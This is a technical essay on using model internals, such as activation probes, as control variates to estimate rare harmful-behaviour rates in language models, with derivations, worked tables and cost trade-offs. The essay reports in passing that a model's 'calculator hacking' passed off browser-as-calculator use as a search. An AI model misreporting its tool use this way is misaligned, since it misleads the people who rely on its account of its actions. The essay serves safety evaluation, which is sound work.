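# Using model internals as control variates when estimating rare harmful behaviour

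## The failure rate, the sampling problem and the control variate

A control variate is an easy measurement that a statistician takes alongside a harder one to cancel part of the random error in the harder one's average. It is a standard tool of simulation in fields such as finance. People who test large language models also have reason to want it, because they need to know how often a model does something harmful, and the harm may occur only once in a hundred thousand responses. Anyone who holds a model's weights can record the numbers it computes on the way to each word, which provides an unusual supply of easy measurements. Whether those numbers can serve as control variates depends on some elementary statistics and on the resources each step of an evaluation requires.

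### What the failure rate measures

A failure is an instance of the harmful behaviour under study. A run is one input and one output that the model samples for it. Y is 1 if the run contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate, p, is the average of Y over a stated distribution of inputs and outputs, which is the probability that a run drawn from that distribution contains a failure. The rate depends on the distribution, so the same model has quite different failure rates on ordinary chat traffic and on a list of requests for bomb-making instructions.

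For example, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. The technical account of this work by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, defines the prevalence of a misbehaviour as its frequency when one draws a conversation from this pool and then one reply from the new model. This prevalence is p for inputs that come from ordinary users.

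Y is known only after a human or a strong judge model reads the run and labels it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, at high reasoning effort, as the judge, and they note that their rates describe its verdicts, which may be imperfect. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one of the two researchers scored 200 responses by hand without seeing the automated labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of responses, and the judge caught 76% of the failures that the human found. Reducing sampling noise does not correct the judge's errors, or errors that arise because simulated runs differ from real use. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" (the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search) per 100,000 turns, but the released model produced 35.2. They attribute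 the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

The failure rate p can be low for two reasons. The model may behave well on almost every input and badly on a few unusual ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers such inputs and failure probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Or the input may stay fixed, with failures in only a small fraction of the replies the model could generate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

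Most evaluations contain a mixture of the two. Broadwater and Broadwater give each prompt i its own failure probability $p_i$, and p is then the average of the $p_i$ over prompts. The variance of Y for a randomly drawn run splits accordingly:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The first term comes from chance in the output and the second from differences between inputs. If an evaluator draws a fresh input for every run, the split makes no difference to the plain count, but it matters when choosing a signal, because a quantity computed from the input alone cannot track random variation in the output.

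Estimating p is also different from finding the prompts that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 benchmark prompts and measured a failure rate of 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554.

### Why counting is expensive

The plain method, which statisticians call crude Monte Carlo, is to draw n independent runs, label them all and take the mean of Y. This estimate is unbiased and has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For a tiny p that variance looks reassuringly small, but it is the wrong thing to look at. An evaluator who always answered "zero" would be off by only 0.0001 when p is 0.0001, and would have learned nothing. For this reason Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*,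 measure the error against p itself. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The product np is the expected number of failures, and the relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on it. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means a million runs at p = 0.0001 and a hundred million at p = 0.000001. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

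Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give a somewhat lower figure, on the order of $10^6$ samples for a probability near $10^{-5}$. By the formula, that many samples would yield about ten failures and a relative standard error of about 32%, enough to estimate the order of magnitude. They explain that such small probabilities matter because a behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$ would still occur thousands of times a day in ChatGPT, which reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages daily.

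Estimates from samples that are too small can be misleading as well as imprecise. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, point out that a failure with probability p takes 1/p runs on average to occur once. An evaluator who sees no failures gets an absurd confidence interval from zero to zero, and one who sees a failure early will overestimate both the rate and its variance. With 10,000 runs at p = 0.0001, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37%.

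Large developers face this limit too. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases but does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even if all of those conversations went into a single estimate, a behaviour at that rate would appear six or seven times, giving a relative standard error of about 39%.

### The control variate

Suppose that each run also yields a signal S, some cheap number that tends to be higher when the run is a failure, and suppose that the evaluator knows E[S], the signal's average over the whole distribution. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, make this second condition part of the definition: a function of the model's output counts as a control variate only if one can compute its mean efficiently. The estimator is

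$$\hat p = \mathrm{mean}(Y) - \beta\,\bigl(\mathrm{mean}(S) - \mathrm{E}[S]\bigr)$$

The bracket is the sampling error in the signal, which the evaluator can calculate exactly. If the sample contains too many high-signal runs, it probably contains too many failures as well, so the correction lowers the estimate. The bracket averages zero over repeated samples, so the correction adds no bias for any coefficient β that the evaluator fixes in advance.

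The best β follows from a line of calculus. For n independent runs, n times the variance of the estimator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$$

This is a parabola in β. Its slope, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$, is zero at

$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

Putting this value back leaves $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)^2/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. With ρ for the correlation of Y and S, that equals $\mathrm{Var}(Y)(1-\rho^2)$. The variance ratio, meaning the variance with the method divided by the variance of plain sampling, is therefore

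$$1-\rho^2$$

The sign of ρ does not matter, so a signal that falls when failures rise is just as useful as one that rises with them. The coefficient β does not have to equal its ideal value $\beta^*$ exactly. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) notes that any β strictly between 0 and $2\beta^*$ gives a better estimate than no correction, while a β with the wrong sign, or more than twice the size of $\beta^*$, gives a worse one.

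The variance reduction depends on the square of the correlation, so moderately correlated signals help much less than strongly correlated ones. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of Glasserman's textbook on Monte Carlo simulation, shows that a correlation of 0.95 is equivalent to about ten times as many runs, 0.90 to about five times, and 0.70 to only about twice. High correlations are harder to reach when failures are rare, because false alarms on even a small share of the harmless runs can outnumber the failures.

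The cancellation is easier to see with common events than with rare ones. Suppose 20% of runs fail and the signal is a binary flag that is also raised in 20% of runs. Four fifths of the flagged runs are failures, so 16% of all runs are both flagged and failures. If flags and failures were independent, the overlap would be 4%, so the covariance is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Both variances are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so β and ρ are both 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75, and the variance ratio is 1 − ρ² = 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375.

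Three evaluators now label 100 runs each:

| Failures seen | Flags seen | Plain estimate | Correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26 | 0.250 | −0.75 × (0.26 − 0.20) = −0.045 | 0.205 |
| 17 | 15 | 0.170 | −0.75 × (0.15 − 0.20) = +0.0375 | 0.2075 |
| 20 | 24 | 0.200 | −0.75 × (0.24 − 0.20) = −0.030 | 0.170 |

The first two drew unrepresentative samples, and the correction improved their estimates because the flag rate was off in the same direction as the failure rate. The third estimate was already right, and the correction made it worse because the sample had too many flags but not too many failures. Over many repetitions, the corrections help more than they hurt, and the standard error falls from 0.040 to about 0.026. Plain counting would need 229 runs to match that.

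In the example, the 20% flag rate was given. The mean of a control variate is sometimes known by construction. Amini and colleagues discuss such a control variate for comparing two language models. It is the probability that the second model gives to a text, divided by the probability that the first gives it, minus one. Its mean over texts sampled from the first model is exactly zero, provided that the second never produces a text that the first cannot. More often, the evaluator has to estimate the mean by computing the signal on a much larger set of unlabelled runs.

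Many of the candidate signals are surrogates, which are models or scores that take fewer resources to compute and stand in for the full model or the label. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues warn that replacing the labels entirely with a surrogate, even a good one, generally biases the estimate, and that this bias becomes more of a problem as the label budget grows. A control variate uses the surrogate only to adjust an average of true labels, so a poor surrogate wastes effort but does not bias the estimate.

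Two other techniques aim to reduce the same noise by changing which runs the evaluator draws. Importance sampling draws from another distribution, the proposal, under which failures are more common, and multiplies each outcome by the ratio of the run's original probability to its probability under the proposal. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but Bai and colleagues stress that the variance depends heavily on the choice of proposal. Stratified sampling, as Mascagni describes it in *General Principles of Monte Carlo*, divides the range of possibilities into pieces and samples each piece separately. The evaluator then weights each piece's failure rate by that piece's share of the total probability. If the pieces are well chosen, the variance is smaller than under plain sampling.

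### Model internals and the three costs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic defined by its weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one token according to these probabilities. The model's internals are its weights, activations and next-token probabilities, as opposed to the text that a user sees.

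Raw activations are thousands of numbers per token, so they have to be reduced to a single number, S, usually with a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe as a small logistic regression classifier or neural network that engineers train on the deployed model's activations, and reports that probes perform better than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

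Running the model, reading the signal and labelling the run all take resources in an evaluation. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives approximate formulas for the compute needed to read the signal. A probe that averages activations over a response of L tokens needs about LH + 2H operations, where H is the number of activations per token in the layer it reads. A separate model with P parameters that reads the same text needs about 2PL operations. For a response of 1,000 tokens, with H at 5,000 and P at 8 billion, the probe needs about 5 million operations and the separate model about 16 trillion.

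That comparison treats the activations the probe reads as a by-product of a run that has already happened. If the evaluator kept only the text of old runs, or cannot access the internals of the model that wrote it, they have to feed the text through a model to get activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tested such replays through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and notes that the extra pass reduces the savings from using a probe.

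So an evaluation can still be expensive even if the probe is cheap. The speed-up figures in *Variance Reduction Techniques* likewise hold only if a run costs about the same with the control variate as without it. Suppose a probe supplies the flag from the example above at negligible cost, a run costs one cent and a label costs two dollars. The evaluator generates 1,000 runs to estimate the flag's mean and labels 100 of them, which costs 210 dollars. The result is as precise as a plain count over about 203 labelled runs, which would cost 407 dollars.

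With the two prices swapped, the 1,000 runs cost 2,000 dollars, and labelling all of them costs only 10 dollars more. When every run is labelled, the signal's mean over the labelled runs equals its mean over all runs, so the bracket in the formula is zero and the probe contributes nothing to the estimate.

Probes are therefore a natural fit when labels are expensive, whether they come from human experts or from a judge model that reasons at length about each transcript. They also suit agentic tasks, where a single run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, as OpenAI observes of coding tasks, and most of the expense comes after the model has read its instructions. An evaluator can run the model on the instructions alone for many tasks, read the activations, and run only a few of those tasks to completion. Liu and colleagues found that activations partway through a response can help identify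 the beginnings that are more likely to end in a failure. Such an early signal helps only to the extent that the failure is already foreseeable when the probe reads the activations.

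## How much variance a signal can remove when failures are rare

The variance ratio is 1 − ρ², so how much a control variate can help depends first on how large ρ² can get when failures are rare. An evaluator can calculate this from a few rates, using formulas that assume the control mean and the ideal coefficient are known exactly. Real evaluations fall somewhat short of that, so the formulas give an upper bound on the variance reduction.

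### Yes/no signals

Let S be a flag, equal to 1 on the runs it marks and 0 on the others. Write r for its recall, the share of failures that it marks, and f for its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that it marks. The share of all runs that carry a flag is then

$$s = pr + (1-p)f$$

and the precision, the share of flagged runs that are failures, is pr/s.

A run is both flagged and a failure with probability pr. If flags and failures were independent, that probability would be ps, so the covariance is pr − ps = p(r − s). The variance of Y is p(1 − p) and the variance of S is s(1 − s). Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

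$$\rho^2 = \frac{p\,(r-s)^2}{(1-p)\,s\,(1-s)} = \frac{r-s}{1-s}\times\frac{\text{precision}-p}{1-p}$$

The first factor is recall corrected for chance, because a flag that marks runs at random still catches a share s of the failures. The second is precision corrected for chance, because a random flag has precision p. In a paper on medical prediction, *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, Gleiss (2025) calls them the degree of necessity and the degree of sufficiency. Their product is the share of the variation in a yes/no outcome that a yes/no marker explains.

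When failures and flags are both rare, p and s are tiny and the allowances hardly matter:

$$\rho^2 \approx \text{precision}\times\text{recall}$$

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the corresponding limit for ρ and provides a computer-checked version of the proof. Crall fixes the numbers of caught failures, missed failures and false alarms, and lets the number of harmless, unflagged runs grow without limit. Crall was studying programs that draw boxes around objects in photographs, where the number of boxes a program correctly leaves undrawn is practically infinite. Ecologists had already noticed the same limit when measuring how often two species occur at the same sites.

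Crall's condition requires more than a small p, because if the number of false alarms stays fixed while the number of harmless runs grows, the false-positive rate must fall towards zero. If a flag keeps marking 10% of harmless runs as p shrinks, precision × recall overstates ρ². At 90% recall, ρ² is about 88% of that product.

A flag with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still remove little variance when failures are very rare. Suppose the failure rate is p = 0.0001, and the flag has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million runs contain about 100 failures. The flag catches 90 of them but also marks about 1,000 harmless runs, so its precision is 90/1,090, or 8.3%, and ρ² is about 0.074. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes 1,000,000 labelled runs with plain counting and about 926,000 with the flag. If the evaluator labels the full million anyway,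 the flag reduces the relative standard error from 10% to 9.6%.

The approximation is very good here. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an exact formula for the correlation that uses two further rates, specificity (the share of harmless runs without a flag) and negative predictive value (NPV, the share of unflagged runs that are harmless):

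$$\rho = \sqrt{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}\cdot\text{specificity}\cdot\text{NPV}} - \sqrt{(1-\text{precision})(1-\text{recall})(1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{NPV})}$$

In the example, specificity and NPV are both almost 1, so the first root is 0.2725, close to the 0.2726 that precision and recall give alone. The second root is 0.00003.

The same flag would be very useful for a more common failure:

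| Failure rate p | Precision | ρ² | Runs for 10% relative standard error, plain | Same, with the flag | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 0.880 | 900 | 108 | 792 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 0.809 | 9,900 | 1,890 | 8,010 |
| 0.1% | 47.4% | 0.426 | 99,900 | 57,300 | 42,600 |
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 0.074 | 1,000,000 | 926,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.008 | 10,000,000 | 9,920,000 | 80,000 |

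Recall and false-positive rate are the same in every row, so the decline comes entirely from the falling base rate. Once false alarms far outnumber caught failures, precision is roughly pr/f, which makes ρ² roughly pr²/f. Because ρ² then shrinks in proportion to p while the number of runs that plain counting needs grows in proportion to 1/p, the number of runs saved levels off at about 81,000 as failures become rarer.

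To halve the variance at p = 0.0001, the flag would need a precision of about 56%, because 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. That allows only 72 false alarms per million harmless runs, a false-positive rate of about 0.007%, compared with the flag's actual rate of 0.1%. Raising recall to 100% at the actual false-positive rate would bring ρ² to only 0.09, whereas a flag that missed half of the failures but never raised a false alarm would reach 0.5. A threshold for reducing variance should therefore be much higher than one for catching every failure.

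The money saved is even smaller if the evaluator has to estimate the control mean from extra runs. If each run costs one cent and each label costs two dollars, a plain count that generates and labels a million runs costs 2.01 million dollars. If reading the flag is free, the cheapest design with the same precision generates about 3.8 million runs and labels 944,000 of them, for about 1.93 million dollars. This saves 4%, which may not cover the cost of building the flag. The limit applies to correcting a plain random sample, and an evaluator who uses the same flag to choose which runs to label can save much more.

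### Scores

Most probes output a number, and turning it into a flag discards information. To find how much variance the best use of that information would remove, let X be everything the signal is computed from, such as a run's activations at one layer. The calibrated score g is the true probability of failure given X, so 30% of runs with g = 0.3 fail.

Consider any signal h that someone computes from X. The average of Y over runs that share the same X is g, so Y and g have the same covariance with h. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the square of that covariance to Var(g)Var(h). Dividing by the variances of Y and h gives

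$$\rho^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{p(1-p)}$$

The score g reaches this limit, with an ideal coefficient of 1. No function of X can do better, however complex the network that computes it.

The variance of g is an awkward thing to picture, but one more step turns it into something familiar. By the same averaging argument, E[gY] = E[g²]. Since Y is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere, E[gY] is also p times the average of g over the runs that fail. Therefore Var(g) = p E[g | failure] − p², and the largest possible reduction is

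$$\rho^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[g \mid \text{failure}] - p}{1-p}$$

When the failure rate p is small, the fraction of variance removed is almost exactly the average probability that the score assigns to runs that fail. Halving the variance therefore requires a score that assigns failures an average probability of one half before anyone has labelled them, which is difficult when only one run in ten thousand fails.

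Statisticians call this quantity Tjur's coefficient of discrimination. Tjur defined it as the average predicted probability among cases where the event happened, minus the average among cases where it did not. Gleiss explains that for a calibrated model it equals Var(g) divided by p(1 − p). The two forms agree because the mean of g over all runs is p, so its mean over failures determines its mean over harmless runs.

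Gleiss analyses data from 578 Covid-19 patients, of whom 14.7% died in hospital after the fourth day. A model that used only age predicted an average risk of 33.1% for the patients who died and 11.5% for the others, a difference of about 0.22. Using this predicted risk as a control variate would remove about 22% of the variance from an estimate of the death rate, if the average predicted risk in the wider population were known. Adding fever and six blood measurements to the model raised the difference to 0.48. Gleiss computed both differences on the same patients used to fit the models, so they are probably slightly too high.

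When Gleiss replaced age in the same data with a yes/no variable for being over 71, the explained share of the variation fell from 0.23 to 0.16. (The 0.23 comes from the variance formula, which differs slightly from Tjur's difference in a finite sample.) An evaluator with a continuous score should generally use it without applying a threshold.

In the running example, a calibrated score based only on the flag is 8.3% for flagged runs and about 0.001% for the rest. Since 90% of the failures are flagged, the average score over failures is 0.9 × 8.3%, or about 7.4%, so the new formula gives the same ceiling as before.

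The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how good a classifier is, can be badly misleading here. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, with ties counting half. The flag in the example has an area of 0.95, which most people would call very good, but it removes only 7.4% of the variance. The area does not depend on the failure rate, so it cannot show that the flag removes little variance because failures are rare.

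The other mistake is to put the raw output of an uncalibrated probe into the formula. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 on every flagged run and 0 on every other, and its average output over failures is 0.81. The formula would then wrongly give a variance reduction of 81%. Researchers often train probes on sets where half of the examples are failures, and a probe trained that way will overstate the probability of failure when almost every run is harmless. A quick check is to compare the probe's average output over all runs with the estimated failure rate. In this example, the average output is about 0.001 and the failure rate is 0.0001, so the probe overstates the risk about tenfold. A mismatch shows that the probe is uncalibrated, although an uncalibrated probe can also pass this check.

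### Signals that read only the prompt

Some signals are available before the model writes anything. Their ceiling follows directly from the formula for calibrated scores. If prompt i leads to failure with probability $p_i$, no function of the prompt can predict failure better than $p_i$ itself. The calibrated score is therefore $g = p_i$, and

$$\rho^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i \mid \text{failure}] - p}{1-p}$$

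The numerator of the middle expression is the part of the variance that comes from differences between inputs. The right-hand expression is easier to use. If no prompt fails more than 1% of the time, the average of $p_i$ over failures cannot exceed 1%, so a prompt-only signal can remove at most about 1% of the variance, even if the evaluator knows every $p_i$ exactly. At best, an evaluator who needed a million labelled runs would need about 990,000 for the same precision.

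How much variance a prompt-only signal can remove depends on the prompts that failures typically come from, which can be very different from the typical prompt. If half of all failures come from a few trigger prompts that fail every time, and half from ordinary prompts that fail once in a thousand runs, the average of $p_i$ over failures is about 0.5. A perfect prompt-only signal could then halve the variance, even if the triggers are a tiny share of the prompts. With ordinary prompts alone, it could remove at most 0.1% of the variance.

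An evaluator can get a rough idea of which case applies by rerunning prompts that have already produced a failure. If a fresh sample of failures came from plain sampling and the evaluator runs each of their prompts once more, the share that fails again estimates E[$p_i$ | failure]. If 3 out of 100 fail again, a signal based only on the prompt can remove at most about 3% of the variance, and work on a better prompt classifier is mostly wasted. The reruns take very little compute compared with the search for the first 100 failures.

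How the evaluator draws prompts also matters. Many benchmarks run each prompt on a fixed list the same number of times. The sample then contains every prompt in exactly the right proportion, so the sample mean of any prompt-only signal equals its control mean, and the correction is zero. With this design, only signals computed using at least part of the output can reduce variance, and the prompt-only limit does not apply to them.

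### Relative error as failures become rarer

A gain of 7.4% is still a gain, and someone might hope that better signals will gradually make rare failures affordable. The trouble is how quickly the signals have to improve. With a control variate, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho^2)(1-p)}{np}}$$

If ρ² stays constant, the relative error grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$ as failures become rarer, as it does with plain sampling. Even with a signal that always removed 90% of the variance, keeping the relative error steady would take ten times as many runs each time p fell by a factor of ten. With a fixed number of runs, it stays steady only if 1 − ρ² shrinks in proportion to p.

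When p is 1%, 10,000 plain runs give a relative standard error of 10%. Matching that with 10,000 runs at p = 0.0001 requires 1 − ρ² to be about 0.01. A flag could achieve this with precision and recall both at 99.5%, and its false-positive rate would have to be about one in two million. At p = 0.000001, precision and recall would both have to be 99.995%, with one false alarm in twenty billion harmless runs. A flag that accurate would agree with the label on practically every run, so the evaluator could simply use the flag rate as the estimate of the failure rate.

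Researchers who simulate rare events in engineering and finance have names for these distinctions. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, examines how an estimator's relative error changes as the event's probability p goes to zero. Relative error is the standard deviation of one run's estimate divided by p. An estimator has bounded relative error if this ratio stays below some fixed number however rare the event becomes, so a fixed number of runs is enough for a given relative precision. If the ratio goes to zero, the same precision takes fewer runs as the event gets rarer. Logarithmic efficiency is slightly weaker than bounded relative error and allows the ratio to grow slowly. A plain 0/1 count has none of these properties, since its squared relative error is about 1/p.

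Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, put the difference in terms of variance. Plain sampling has a variance of order p per run, and methods for rare events aim to reduce it to order p², up to a logarithmic factor. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most εp with confidence 1 − α is

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2 p^2 \alpha}$$

where σ² is the variance per run. If σ² is of order p², the p² cancels and rarity no longer drives the cost. A control variate with a constant ρ² leaves it at order p. The inequality is quite conservative (for 10% error with 95% confidence at p = 0.0001 it asks for 20 million plain runs), but the way in which n depends on p is the same for sharper bounds.

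L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that these properties ignore how much computing each run takes, and that an estimator with bounded relative error can still have a variance that is very hard to estimate. Comparing two methods by their observed variances may therefore give little evidence about which is better when the comparison includes very few failures.

Some methods that use control variates do achieve bounded or vanishing relative error. The clearest example is in *On the Efficient Simulation of the Left-Tail* (Alouini, Ben Rached and colleagues, 2017), which concerns the probability that a sum of correlated positive quantities falls below a very low threshold. In wireless communication, this is the probability that the total signal is too weak to use. The paper covers cases where one component dominates, meaning that an extremely low sum is low essentially because that component is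 low.

The control variate there is the event that the dominant component alone falls below the threshold. Its probability can be computed exactly from the normal distribution, so the control mean doesn't have to be estimated by sampling. Its recall is perfect, because a sum of positive numbers can't be below the threshold unless each of them is. Its precision approaches 100% as the threshold goes to zero, because the other components become negligible. Alouini and colleagues prove that the correlation tends to 1 and the relative error tends to 0.

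However, they combine this control with importance sampling rather than plain sampling. Under their proposal, the dominant component falls below the threshold half of the time, which alone gives logarithmic efficiency. The control then removes most of the remaining noise. With plain sampling, the control would not be enough. Their asymptotic formulas imply that false alarms, as a share of all flags, shrink roughly like a power of the threshold, while the probability of the event shrinks faster than any power. So 1 − ρ² would go to zero far more slowly than p, and the relative error would still grow without limit.

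*Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails* also uses control variates to supplement another method. It estimates the chance that a sum of random quantities exceeds a high level when single terms can be enormous. Conditional Monte Carlo achieves bounded relative error by replacing the 0/1 outcome of a run with its exact probability given part of the run's randomness. Control variates and stratification improve the estimates further when the number of terms is also random. By contrast, *Control Variates for Probability and Quantile Estimation* builds its estimators around control variates, and it singles out probabilities near zero or one as cases where precision matters most. This is compatible with the ceiling, since an engineer who knows the system's equations may be able to construct a control that almost coincides with the event. A language model offers no obvious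 signal that, like the dominant component, has a known probability and almost no false alarms.

### Learned controls and rare peaks

Without such an equation, an evaluator can try to learn the control from data. *When can Regression-Adjusted Control Variates Help?* (Blanchet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how much this can help and finds that the answer depends on whether rare extreme events exist. Its theorem is not about rare failures in language models, though the abstract almost reads as if it were, so it takes some care to work out which conclusions carry over.

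The paper considers an unknown function h on the unit cube in d dimensions. A statistician sees its exact values at n points, drawn independently and uniformly, and wants to estimate the integral of $h^q$, the q-th moment. The function belongs to a Sobolev space, which means that h and its derivatives up to order k, raised in absolute value to some power m, have finite integrals. (The paper calls this power p, but it is unrelated to a failure rate.) A larger k means a smoother function. The theorems assume that m is greater than 2 and concern the average error on the worst function in the space.

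The learned control works in three steps. The statistician fits an approximation $\hat h$ to half of the points, computes the integral of $\hat h^q$, and then uses the other half of the points to estimate the average difference between $h^q$ and $\hat h^q$. The paper assumes that the fitting method learns h at the best possible rate, and that the integral of the fitted function is available exactly. Whether the control helps depends on the condition

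$$\frac{k}{d} > \frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{2q}$$

When k/d is above the threshold, the learned control improves on the usual Monte Carlo rate, in which the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and no other estimator has a better worst-case rate. When k/d is below the threshold, the function can have peaks so tall and narrow that $h^q$ has infinite variance, and learned controls don't improve the rate. A cruder method then achieves the best rate by cutting off values beyond a limit that depends on n and averaging what remains.

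For example, when d = 24, m = 4 and q = 3, the threshold is at k = 2. With k = 3, the error shrinks like $n^{-0.625}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about 40 times as many points, compared with 100 times at the usual rate. With k = 1, the best possible rate is $n^{-0.375}$, and the same reduction takes about 460 times as many points.

The negative half of this result does not directly cover a failure indicator. The theorem concerns functions whose variance may be infinite, but Y is always 0 or 1, so raising it to any power leaves it unchanged and its variance can never exceed 1/4. Rarity makes that variance large only relative to p². Even in the paper's own setting, the bad case requires a higher moment. For an ordinary average (q = 1), the right-hand side of the condition is negative for every m above 2, so the condition always holds.

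The positive half of the theorem is also hard to apply here. Its gains depend on smoothness, but an indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between harmless and harmful. The theorem also assumes that inputs are points in a cube of fixed dimension, which texts are not. Finally, it describes how fast the error falls as n grows for a fixed class of functions. It does not rule out a control that reduces the error by a useful constant factor, or cover the case where n stays fixed and p shrinks.

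One idea in the proof does apply to rare failures. To show that no method can do well, Blanchet and colleagues divide the cube into a number of small cells proportional to n and place a single bump in one of them. All n random points have a substantial chance of missing that cell, and if they do, a statistician cannot tell whether the bump exists. With exactly n cells, this chance is about 37%, the same as the chance that an evaluator sees no failures in 10,000 runs at p = 0.0001. A probe trained on a sample with no failures has no examples of the behaviour to learn from. The evaluator has to get examples another way, such as by provoking failures on purpose, and these may not resemble the failures that occur naturally.

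Another result in the paper, on noisy observations, is closer to testing a language model. It concerns estimating an ordinary integral of a smooth function from values observed with Gaussian noise. If the noise shrinks as n grows, a learned control can improve the rate. If the noise keeps a fixed size, the best possible rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the same as without a control, however smooth the function is. In language model testing, $p_i$ corresponds to the smooth function and the randomness of a single reply to the noise, although that noise takes only two values and is not Gaussian. Even a perfect fit of $p_i$ would therefore still be subject to the prompt-only limit.

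## Cheap scores from probes, judges and smaller models

The limits on ρ² apply when the evaluator knows the control mean exactly. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it, whether it is a probe's average output over a chatbot's traffic or the share of transcripts that a small judge model would flag. This means scoring many runs without labelling them. The extra scoring costs money and the estimated mean adds noise, so a signal that would help if the mean were known may not be worth using.

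### Estimating the control mean

Suppose the evaluator scores N runs and labels a random n of them. The correction then compares the average score of the labelled runs with the average over all N:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{mean}_n(Y) - \beta\,\bigl(\mathrm{mean}_n(S) - \mathrm{mean}_N(S)\bigr)$$

To find the variance, split each outcome into a part that follows the score and a remainder, Y = β\*S + e. With the ideal coefficient β\*, the remainder e is uncorrelated with the score. The part that follows the score has variance ρ²Var(Y), and e has variance (1 − ρ²)Var(Y). When we put this into the formula, the two terms in mean_n(S) cancel and leave

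$$\hat p = \mathrm{mean}_n(e) + \beta^*\,\mathrm{mean}_N(S)$$

These two averages are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \mathrm{Var}(Y)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

The labels only have to average out the part of failure that the score cannot predict, while the much larger scored sample averages out the rest. If N equals n, the formula gives the plain variance Var(Y)/n. As N grows, the share of variance removed rises towards ρ², reaching 90% of that limit when N is ten times n and 95% when N is twenty times n. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) also found that the gains levelled off at around 10 to 20 unlabelled observations per label in simulations with 50 labels.

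When failures are rare, scoring even ten runs per label means scoring a lot of runs. At p = 0.0001, the flag with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a ρ² of 0.074. With ten scored runs per label, the evaluator needs about 933,000 labels instead of a million, but has to score 9.3 million runs, or about 140 for each label saved.

### Dividing a budget between scores and labels

Whether this is a good trade depends on prices. Let a label cost one unit and a score cost w units, and suppose for now that the runs already exist, for example in a log of past conversations. The total cost is n + wN. Multiplying the cost by the bracket in the variance formula gives

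$$(1-\rho^2) + w\rho^2 + w(1-\rho^2)\frac{N}{n} + \rho^2\frac{n}{N}$$

Only the ratio N/n is left to choose. The last two terms have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$\frac{N}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{w\,(1-\rho^2)}}$$

With this split, the whole expression becomes

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{w\rho^2}\right)^2$$

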